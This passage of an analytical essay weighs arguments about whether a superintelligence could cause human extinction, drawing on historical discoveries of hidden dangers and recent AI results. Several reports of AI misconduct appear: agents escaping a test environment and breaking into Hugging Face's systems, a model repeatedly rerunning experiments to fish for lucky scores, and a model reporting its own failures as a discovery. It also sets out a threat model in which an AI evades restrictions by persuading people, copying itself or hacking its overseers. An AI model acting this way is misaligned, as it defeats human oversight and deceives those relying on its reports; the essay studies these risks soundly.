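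Humans had already thought of all of these, and most of them would cause far less than extinction. The world economy could recover from billions of dollars in damage. In the disease scenario, humans rather than an AI carry out the attack, and the scenario leaves out what happens to communities that isolate themselves. Only the paper clip factories would clearly leave no survivors, and that thought experiment assumes that nobody can stop the AI. So readers who asked "how exactly?" got a list of dangers, but no account of how the last people would die.

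Forlini complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini still thought the warning had value, partly because a post with few details might encourage other insiders to speak up without feeling they had to prove everything. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the extinction arguments were science fiction and helped AI companies recruit. The recruiting benefit might explain why companies tolerate such talk, but it doesn't affect whether the talk is true. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares when he left.

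Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes a middle position. He calls it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but wants people to debate AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, each of which would have its own solutions. He adds that nobody has proved that self-improving AI would lead to the outcomes these researchers forecast. He expects such AI to improve unevenly, because current models are superhuman at some mathematics and software work but weak at other kinds of reasoning.

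However, Lambert also thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. This is an estimate too, and it needs as much support as Hubinger's. If nobody can justify 10 percent, the right figure might be 0.001 percent or 40 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

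### Who has to prove what

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger's warning to one from Boeing's head of safety, who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The manufacturer would then have to show that the aircraft was safe, without passengers having to name the part that would fail. By this standard, people who demand a pathway to extinction from Coxon are asking the wrong side for proof.

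The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics are right that anyone who asserts a 10 percent chance of extinction should explain why they chose 10 rather than 1 or 50. But a company that wants to build a superintelligence should also give the public a reason to think it will be safe. The fact that nobody has named a way it could cause extinction is a poor reason, because nobody in 1900 could have named nuclear war either.

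But Boeing can meet its burden of proof, because engineers know how wings fail and can bend one until it breaks. No company could prove that there are no unknown ways to cause extinction. A regulator who demanded that proof from everyone would have to ban the new wheat as well, so the regulator needs a reason to treat a superintelligence differently.

An important difference between wheat and a superintelligence is that wheat doesn't make plans. A superintelligence could search for ways to reach a goal, discard the ones that fail and try again when people block it. People who fear it expect an unknown method because of what they believe about the superintelligence itself, and they don't offer the method as evidence. This difference also weakens the point about unknown defences, which would balance unknown attacks only if somebody equally capable were looking for them. Whether humans would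 have such help is one of the things Kraus and Yudkowsky disagree about.

Governments can act without a named method, as Newport's proposal shows. He thinks Hubinger is really worried about programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry out whatever it outputs, with hacking tools, few safety checks and sometimes days without supervision. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent or threaten human existence by themselves, but he still demands that companies stop making them more powerful.

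### Predicting an outcome without a path

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains that they separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". The exact steps are a hard call, because small changes in the world could alter them completely. They consider the final outcome an easy call, like predicting that someone playing chess against Deep Blue will lose.

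People often predict an outcome without knowing each step that leads to it. For example, nobody can follow a single molecule through a glass of warm water, but people still know that the ice in it will melt, because they have seen ice melt many times and because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat.

In chess the evidence is a record of past games, from which statisticians calculate ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the standard formula gives that player an expected share of the points of

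1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 91 percent, and a lead of 800 about 99 percent. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics, so it predicts results without predicting any moves. But it works only because the players, or others they have played, have met in many earlier chess games, so it can't be used to predict who would win at tennis.

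An easy judgment about extinction would require a record of superintelligences winning conflicts in the physical world, but none exists because nobody has built a superintelligence. The best substitutes are contests involving weaker AI systems and conflicts between more and less intelligent creatures.

AI systems have a short record in physical contests. In June 2022 a drone flown by Swift, an AI from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, the course was fixed, and the humans were trying to fly faster, not to shut Swift down. An incident closer to a real conflict came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lambert writes that agents of this kind are getting around the intended path with skills nobody knew they had, and that OpenAI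 did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. This is evidence that AI can beat human defences by unexpected means. But it happened on computer networks, where an agent can act directly and easily try again, and the agents did not have to manufacture anything or find anyone.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that intelligence gives less of an advantage than people often assume. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because most human power comes from knowledge that societies have accumulated. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of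 the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. Grace therefore doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could quickly develop better weapons than a whole society can.

Most of Grace's evidence concerns small differences in intelligence. The comparison between elephants and gnats involves a large difference, but elephants have never tried to conquer gnats. Grace also expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes would be a society, so Grace's argument works best against a single AI that is only slightly ahead of humans.

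A closer comparison is with human attempts to exterminate other forms of life. Humans eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest through worldwide campaigns that lasted for years. In 1969 they gave up a global campaign to eradicate malaria, and they have killed rats for thousands of years without exterminating them. But the first settlers of New Zealand wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within a couple of centuries, probably without meaning to. Humans are large and breed slowly, as moa did, but live almost everywhere, as rats do. Unlike either animal, they can work out that something is hunting them.

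This record makes it reasonable to take extinction seriously, but it is far too mixed to justify confidence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers this premature, but adds that it is also far too early for sceptics to claim they have been proved right.

### What a formal model would need

A theory of melting ice can predict results that nobody has yet observed. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a theory of AI extinction would need. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economic principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It does not predict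 that extinction will happen, because it applies only to unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice.

They set out a representative argument for it:

- **A1.** People will specify human values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
- **A2.** A wrongly specified goal gives an AI a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
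- **A3.** Taken to the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The AI might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
- **A4.** Restrictions on the AI will fail by default if it is powerful enough.

They give four ways in which A4 could come true, and illustrate them with a robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a human to act for it (A4.1), send a copy of itself to a nearby computer (A4.2) or rub out the chalk (A4.3). Or it could do something nobody foresaw (A4.4), such as discovering a way to "hack" its overseer's mind. They include A4.4 because humans do not fully understand fundamental physics, or know everything that follows from the laws they do understand. People have already found, for example, that they can use Wi-Fi signals to see through walls.

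The argument has the form

A1 and A2 and A3 and (A4.1 or A4.2 or A4.3 or A4.4).

Rejecting A4.4 does not refute the argument, because unforeseen actions are only one way for the AI to get free. It could still bribe somebody, for example. The deaths in A3 also have a familiar cause, the destruction of what people need to live.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model must contain to test each step. In their analogy, Bob says a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, and Alice can't answer him with a model in which the Moon stands still. Likewise, a model that tests A4.4 must allow for dynamics that the AI's designer did not know about. The boat-racing game *Coast Runners* meets this condition to a limited degree, because an AI found it could exploit the scoring by driving in circles.

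For a rigorous proof, the model must also be what they loosely call formally solvable, meaning that a team of outstanding experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal they want to study and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not.

But these requirements conflict. To prove that a strategy is nearly optimal, the experts must show that nothing else the AI could do would be much better. If the world contains a rule they don't know, that rule might allow a much better strategy, and their proof would not cover it. They can complete the proof if they know every rule, but that assumption leaves out the ignorance that A4.4 is about.

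The requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because someone else can know a rule that the AI's designer does not. Suppose Alice designs an AI for a simple grid, and Bob secretly adds a rule that opens a wall when the AI steps on two particular squares. Bob knows all the rules, so he can prove which strategy is best. This doesn't help much, though, because Bob chose the secret rule and decided how much damage it could do. His proof would give no information about whether nature contains a deadly rule of its own. Kovarik and colleagues also require that modellers at least try to represent reality accurately, and modellers cannot deliberately include a fact that nobody knows.

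They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real. Bayes' rule shows why this helps neither side. When somebody learns that nobody has produced a formal proof of the risk, they should multiply their odds that it is real by

P(no proof | risk is real) / P(no proof | risk is not real).

If the mathematics is too hard either way, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the odds hardly change. A sceptic therefore cannot cite the missing proof as evidence of safety, nor can Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difficulty of finding one as evidence of danger.

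The most direct experiments would require building the powerful AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller parts that simpler models can handle. They also note that a model too complicated to solve can still be useful for experiments. Researchers could hide rules like Bob's in a simulated world and measure how often AI systems find them, and whether more capable systems find more.

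## How new extinction mechanisms were discovered in the past

History offers some evidence about whether nature contains deadly facts that nobody knows, a question we cannot answer with simulated worlds. Several times in the past hundred years, scientists noticed a grave danger that almost everyone before them had missed. If people overlooked such dangers before, they are probably overlooking some now, which would support the first step of the claim, that there are ways to cause extinction that nobody has thought of.

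### The chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". He knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy, but physicists could release it only from a few nuclei at a time, and they used far more energy than they got back. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and thought of a way round the problem. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴.

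Szilard didn't know of any element that did this. He suspected beryllium, but only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and his 1934 patent application relied partly on particles that nobody had shown to exist. The physicists he told were unenthusiastic, which was reasonable at the time. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered the fact he was missing, that neutrons could split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

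Fermi still had doubts after the discovery of fission in Berlin. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that he responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" He explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

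People imagined atomic bombs before anyone knew how one could work. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Szilard read the novel in 1932 and treated it as fiction. He remembered it after his idea at the traffic light, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Uranium had always had its dangerous property, but people could not use it in a war until they learned how, so not knowing about it had done them no harm. The discovery led to arsenals that could kill billions of people, though probably not everyone.

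### A fire in the air

According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested as early as 1942 that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse hydrogen atoms in the air and water into helium. This would release more heat, which would fuse more atoms, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. If the reaction had been possible, it would have killed everyone. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk this "ultimate catastrophe".

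Teller and Emil Konopinski studied the problem during the war. In August 1946 they and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. Let G be the rate at which nuclear reactions release energy in a mass of very hot air, and L the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. The reaction can keep itself going only if

L / G < 1.

When the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. L/G still stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 at over 100 billion degrees, but the bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to that temperature. Even if a much larger bomb could, another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction.

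The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory showed that no explosion could start a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Physicists had taken four years to produce the 1946 report and another 33 to settle the question this firmly. They exploded the first bomb in July 1945, before the report was finished. By then their wartime calculations had reassured most of them, and some joked about the danger just before the test.

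### The ozone layer

In the 1930s manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, and later in spray cans. CFCs seemed very safe because the common ones don't burn and aren't poisonous in ordinary use. As *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts, James Lovelock and colleagues reported in 1973 that nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced was still in the air. They wrote that this posed "no conceivable hazard". The next year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that ultraviolet light would break up CFCs high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

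Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, used computer simulations to estimate when people could first have detected human damage to the ozone layer if they had always had today's satellites. They estimated 1957, 17 years before Molina and Rowland's theory. Most of the early damage came from another chemical, carbon tetrachloride, which American industry used as a solvent as early as 1914, about 60 years before anyone recognised the danger to the ozone layer.

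Even after 1974, scientists underestimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that continued production of the two main CFCs at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 5 to 7 percent of the world's ozone. Three years later, British scientists reported that more than half of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, explains in *The Ozone Hole* (2004) why nobody predicted this. Five conditions had to coincide, including extreme cold and the return of sunlight after the polar night. The rate of destruction also rises with the square of the concentration of reactive chlorine. The stratosphere held about six times as much chlorine as it would naturally, so the ozone loss was

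6² = 36

times as great.

*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) credits the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that restricted these chemicals, with starting to heal the hole. But Crutzen thought people had also been lucky. In the abstract of his Nobel lecture, reproduced in *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, he says that "things could have been far worse". *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (Mother Jones, 2010) gives a secondhand account of his reason. The manufacturer DuPont could have used bromine instead of chlorine, and as far as anyone knew, the two were interchangeable. Bromine is 45 times as effective at destroying ozone, so if DuPont had chosen it, the ozone hole might have covered the globe by the 1970s, perhaps before Molina and Rowland had worked out their theory.

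A global ozone hole would have harmed crops and wildlife in every country at once, but it would not necessarily have caused human extinction, because people could have sheltered from the sunlight and tried to protect their food. The ozone case is good evidence that an industry can create a worldwide danger without knowing it, but weaker evidence that such a danger could kill everyone.

### Nuclear winter

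Crutzen also helped discover nuclear winter. In 1982 he and the chemist John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to darken the sky. The following year, a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that the smoke could bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents, even in summer.

Countries had possessed nuclear weapons since 1945, but scientists did not recognize the danger of smoke from burning cities until nearly 40 years later. Recognizing it required no new law of nature, since everyone knew that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight. But military planners had concentrated on blast, heat and radioactive fallout, and it was atmospheric scientists who studied what would happen when the smoke rose.

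In an interview quoted in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord points out that people often talked about nuclear war ending the world before they knew of the mechanism that posed a real threat. He doesn't think they were misguided. Critics who give little weight to dangers without a stated pathway would have dismissed a warning that turned out to be partly right.

Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Later in the 1980s, some climate modellers argued that the cooling would be closer to an autumn than a winter, but since the 2000s others have again found severe and lasting effects. The greatest danger is famine rather than extinction, because some regions would probably stay warm enough to grow food.

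### Mirror bacteria

Many large molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural life almost always uses only one. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, but for years some biologists hoped to. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest exciting research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a leading choice. The enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists discussed the idea with scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

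In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), but nobody had assessed them thoroughly. For the 2024 warning, specialists from many fields worked through the consequences together for the first time.

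Other experts have since examined the warning but have not settled whether it is correct. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism. WHO considers catastrophic harm plausible, but estimates that scientists are probably at least a decade away from being able to create mirror life. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still attributed the warning to "some scientists".

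Unlike with ozone loss, people noticed this danger before its cause existed. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the researchers who gave the warning had once worked towards creating mirror life, and they don't believe anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria. Making the bacteria would be the most direct way to learn how dangerous they would be, but that is what the researchers want to prevent.

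### Do newly found dangers grow or shrink?

Michael Dickens argues in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) that danger has grown with technology. Natural hazards seem the least likely to end human history, dangers that appeared in the twentieth century seem more likely, and dangers from future technology seem the most likely. If the trend continues, the worst dangers may be ones nobody has discovered. Dickens quotes Ord's suggestion that scientists in 1930, asked to list the risks of the next hundred years, would have missed most of those in *The Precipice*. He finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50 percent confident that it is correct.

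In *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, Torres (2015) also expects more powerful technologies to have more devastating side effects. Horse manure was piling up in city streets in the late nineteenth century, and people later welcomed the car as an environmental saviour, but Torres writes that no one foresaw its contribution to global warming. According to Ord, however, the idea that humans could warm the planet dates back to 1896, although scientists did not widely recognise it as a risk until the 1980s.

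Dickens considers a less alarming explanation of the trend, that new dangers look large because people know so little about them. Ord notes that the long record of human survival lowers estimates of the risk from asteroids, but no such record exists for a new technology. Dickens doesn't find this explanation very convincing, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

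One commenter on his essay replied that people had also feared nuclear war because of mechanisms that no longer seem to warrant concern. Many recently discovered risks, the commenter argued, later turned out not to be big problems. The commenter considered both this history and the one Dickens tells to be fairly weak evidence. The five cases above give some support to each side:

| Danger and date | What happened to the estimate of it |
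| --- | --- |
| Chain reaction, 1933 | It grew from "moonshine" to weapons that could destroy cities. |
| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | It shrank to nothing. |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | It grew in 1985. The danger itself then shrank because governments acted. |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | It shrank, then grew again, and is still disputed. |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | It is too early to tell. |

Two estimates grew, one shrank to nothing and two remain unsettled. But choosing other cases could easily change these counts. Polywater and the fear that particle accelerators might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth would each add another danger that vanished. The RAND team's finding about deliberate heating of the climate would add one that grew.

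Of the five dangers, only the burning atmosphere would certainly have killed everyone, and it was impossible. The cases therefore show that scientists have overlooked very serious dangers, but none is a confirmed way to cause extinction. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

Even if most new dangers shrink, people may not have exaggerated them. Suppose scientists discover ten possible dangers and correctly give each a 10 percent chance of being real. The expected number of real ones is

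10 × 0.1 = 1,

so about nine of the ten will disappear when scientists investigate them. The record will look like a series of false alarms even though every estimate was right. To show that people exaggerate new dangers, the commenter would need to compare the original estimates with how many dangers proved real. Few people wrote such estimates down. Fermi gave one for the chain reaction, which turned out to be possible, but a single case cannot show that 10 percent was too low.

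### Theories that nobody had considered

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a more general argument of this kind in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often defend a theory by showing that its rivals are wrong, which works only if they have considered the true theory. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*, and concludes that scientists today have probably missed some too.

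Stanford's examples include Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that each part of a parent's body gave off tiny particles, which gathered in the reproductive organs and built the same part in the child. According to Stanford, he never thought of the possibility that parent and child are alike because both developed from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence did not rule out this possibility.

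Someone could show that CFCs would neither burn nor poison anyone and still be wrong to conclude that they were harmless. Likewise, a study that rules out every known extinction method has not ruled out extinction by an unknown one.

But the comparison is imperfect. Heredity must have a true explanation, so if every known theory is false, the true one has yet to be found. With extinction, even if every known method fails, there may be no other method to find.

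The scientists in Stanford's examples were looking for what they missed. Darwin, for instance, worked on heredity for years. In contrast, very few scientists have ever searched for ways to kill everyone, and weapons designers normally wanted their own side to survive. People may therefore have overlooked even fairly simple extinction methods, which makes it more likely that unconceived ones exist. But if nobody has searched for a method, the failure to find it is little evidence that it is hard to find, and humans might be able to discover it without a superintelligence if they tried.

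Some philosophers also doubt that Stanford's examples tell us much about science today. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, so failures from Darwin's time come from a small, early part of the record. This objection is stronger for well-tested theories than for new technologies, whose effects nobody has had long to study. For example, the ozone hole surprised atmospheric scientists in 1985.

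### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. So far, people have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones. Bostrom thinks the lack of black balls is mostly luck, because people are good at drawing balls but cannot put them back. He asks what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make from common materials, a possibility physicists could not rule out until they understood how a chain reaction would work.

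The urn also makes it possible to ask how much comfort a safe history should give. Suppose people have drawn n balls without finding a black one, and expect to draw m more. If they began by treating every possible proportion of black balls as equally likely, and the draws are random, the probability of at least one black ball in the next m is

m / (n + m + 1).

If people have drawn 1,000 balls without finding a black one and an AI draws another 1,000, the probability that the AI draws a black ball is about 50 percent. But suppose somebody initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the urn contained no black balls, and otherwise made the same assumptions. After 1,000 safe draws, that person should be about 99.9 percent sure that there are none, which leaves only about a 0.05 percent probability of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand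 because of the different starting assumptions, even though the evidence is the same.

The five historical cases cannot show which assumption is right. They are famous because something went wrong or somebody feared it would, and the table leaves out the thousands of inventions that gave nobody reason to worry. Without a fair sample of those, nobody can calculate how often a new technology turns out to be dangerous.

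A black ball also doesn't have to be a way to cause extinction. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated by any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which would leave billions of people alive. And people can't always tell a ball's colour when they draw it. CFCs looked white for about 40 years, and the bromine version might have looked white until it was too late.

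People have sometimes had time to consider the dangers of a technology before anyone could build it. Physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested the first atomic bomb, and biologists who once wanted to create mirror bacteria have decided not to.

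## Whether AI finds what human experts had not conceived

Very few people have searched for extinction methods, so an AI that found a new one might only be the first to look hard. A fairer test of AI is a field where experts have searched for years. Nobody has reported an AI finding an extinction method, so discoveries in other fields are evidence about the second step of the claim only by analogy. The analogy should work best for methods an AI could find by thinking alone, because finding them wouldn't require expensive equipment or facts that only observation can supply, which are two of the barriers Nielsen described.

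### Attacks that cryptographers missed

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages. The company's researchers found the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cryptographers publish their designs so that other experts will try to break them, but those experts had missed this weakness for about four years. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. Its designers knew about the attack for weeks before it became public, and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after it did. HAWK was still only a candidate, so no system in use was at risk.

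In November 2026 Anthropic published a more surprising result, which an internal Claude model had found. It concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on squared paper but seems to be extremely hard in so many dimensions, so cryptographers hide secrets behind questions of this kind. To save computing time, many systems use structured lattices, whose numbers follow a repeating algebraic pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, gives the running time of the new quantum attack as roughly

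n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

With k fixed and constants ignored, the attack takes about 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 1,024, while an attack whose number of steps doubled with every unit of n would take 2¹⁰²⁴. Doubling n multiplies the new attack's steps by only about two million, which is very little by the standards of cryptography. Computer scientists call this kind of growth quasi-polynomial.

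However, the attack's constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards. The new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already infeasible. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, and extra blocks greatly increase the computation the attack needs. CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but expects someone to improve it soon.

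It is unclear whether this counts as something cryptographers had not conceived. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) calls it a new line of attack, since the most practical earlier attacks ignored the algebraic structure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), writes that it scales with n much better than anyone had known or expected. But cryptographers already understood that structure might give attackers an extra way in, so they had thought of the danger, though not of this method. I suspect many extinction methods that humans have not conceived would also be new ways to cause a kind of disaster that somebody had already worried about.

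Anthropic also reported that its search found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. When a capable AI searches hard for a weakness and finds none, that is some evidence that there was little to find. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the AI was to find a weakness if one existed, which nobody knows.

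### 372 problems out of 4,000

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, mostly in mathematics. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

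In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model tried. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, the model's failure on more than nine problems in ten hardly matters if someone can identify the successes. A computer could verify 42 percent of the results because they had complete proofs in Lean.

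One of the model's strongest papers is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a sliver of the region where they might lie. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which excludes a quarter of the region. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full Riemann hypothesis, which puts all these zeros on a single line.

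Another paper gives a model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but they could not extend the result to fractions because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions. The model's proof works without defining them.

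These look like new arguments that the model assembled largely from known parts. Experts knew the same parts but had not seen that they could be combined this way. This kind of novelty is enough for the second step of the claim, since a new combination of familiar technologies would count as an extinction method humans had not thought of. It gives little support to the idea that AI will find methods humans could never understand. Mathematicians have not yet fully understood many of the AI proofs, but Leech and colleagues could already describe the main idea of the zeta paper.

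### Where the models copied

AI research can also be done entirely on computers, but AI's results there are much less impressive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human technique's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none. It repeated nearly identical experiments until one happened to score well, and described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

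Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did not match it either, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

Later models showed similar faults. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and in research tasks they reused existing ideas. In an earlier round of the same tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models.

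The results differ from those in mathematics partly because OpenAI's model had thousands of problems to try, while Owen and Bye set only one. A model that fully solves 6 percent of hard problems would fail on a randomly chosen one 94 percent of the time. Owen and Bye's result is therefore weaker evidence against AI creativity than it seems, though humans had already solved the problem they set.

The other reason is probably the quality of the feedback. A proof is either complete or not, and a program can often check which. A training experiment takes hours, and luck affects the score, so the result can mislead the model or its readers. If this is right, AI does best where it can make many attempts and learn easily and reliably which of them worked, and the difference between thinking and building is only part of the explanation. An AI looking for a way to kill everyone could not test its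 complete plan this way.

### Where only a test can tell

Proteins are a useful case because scientists know the physics that governs them but cannot calculate its consequences very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to design small proteins that would bind to particular target proteins, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, a laboratory tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9 percent, with at least one success for each of the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper.

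The other 287 designs failed, even though each had looked good enough on a computer to be worth testing. Neither GPT-6.2 nor the specialised models could predict which designs would bind, so somebody had to make and test them. To become a drug, a design that binds must also work in the body without doing harm, which takes much longer to test.

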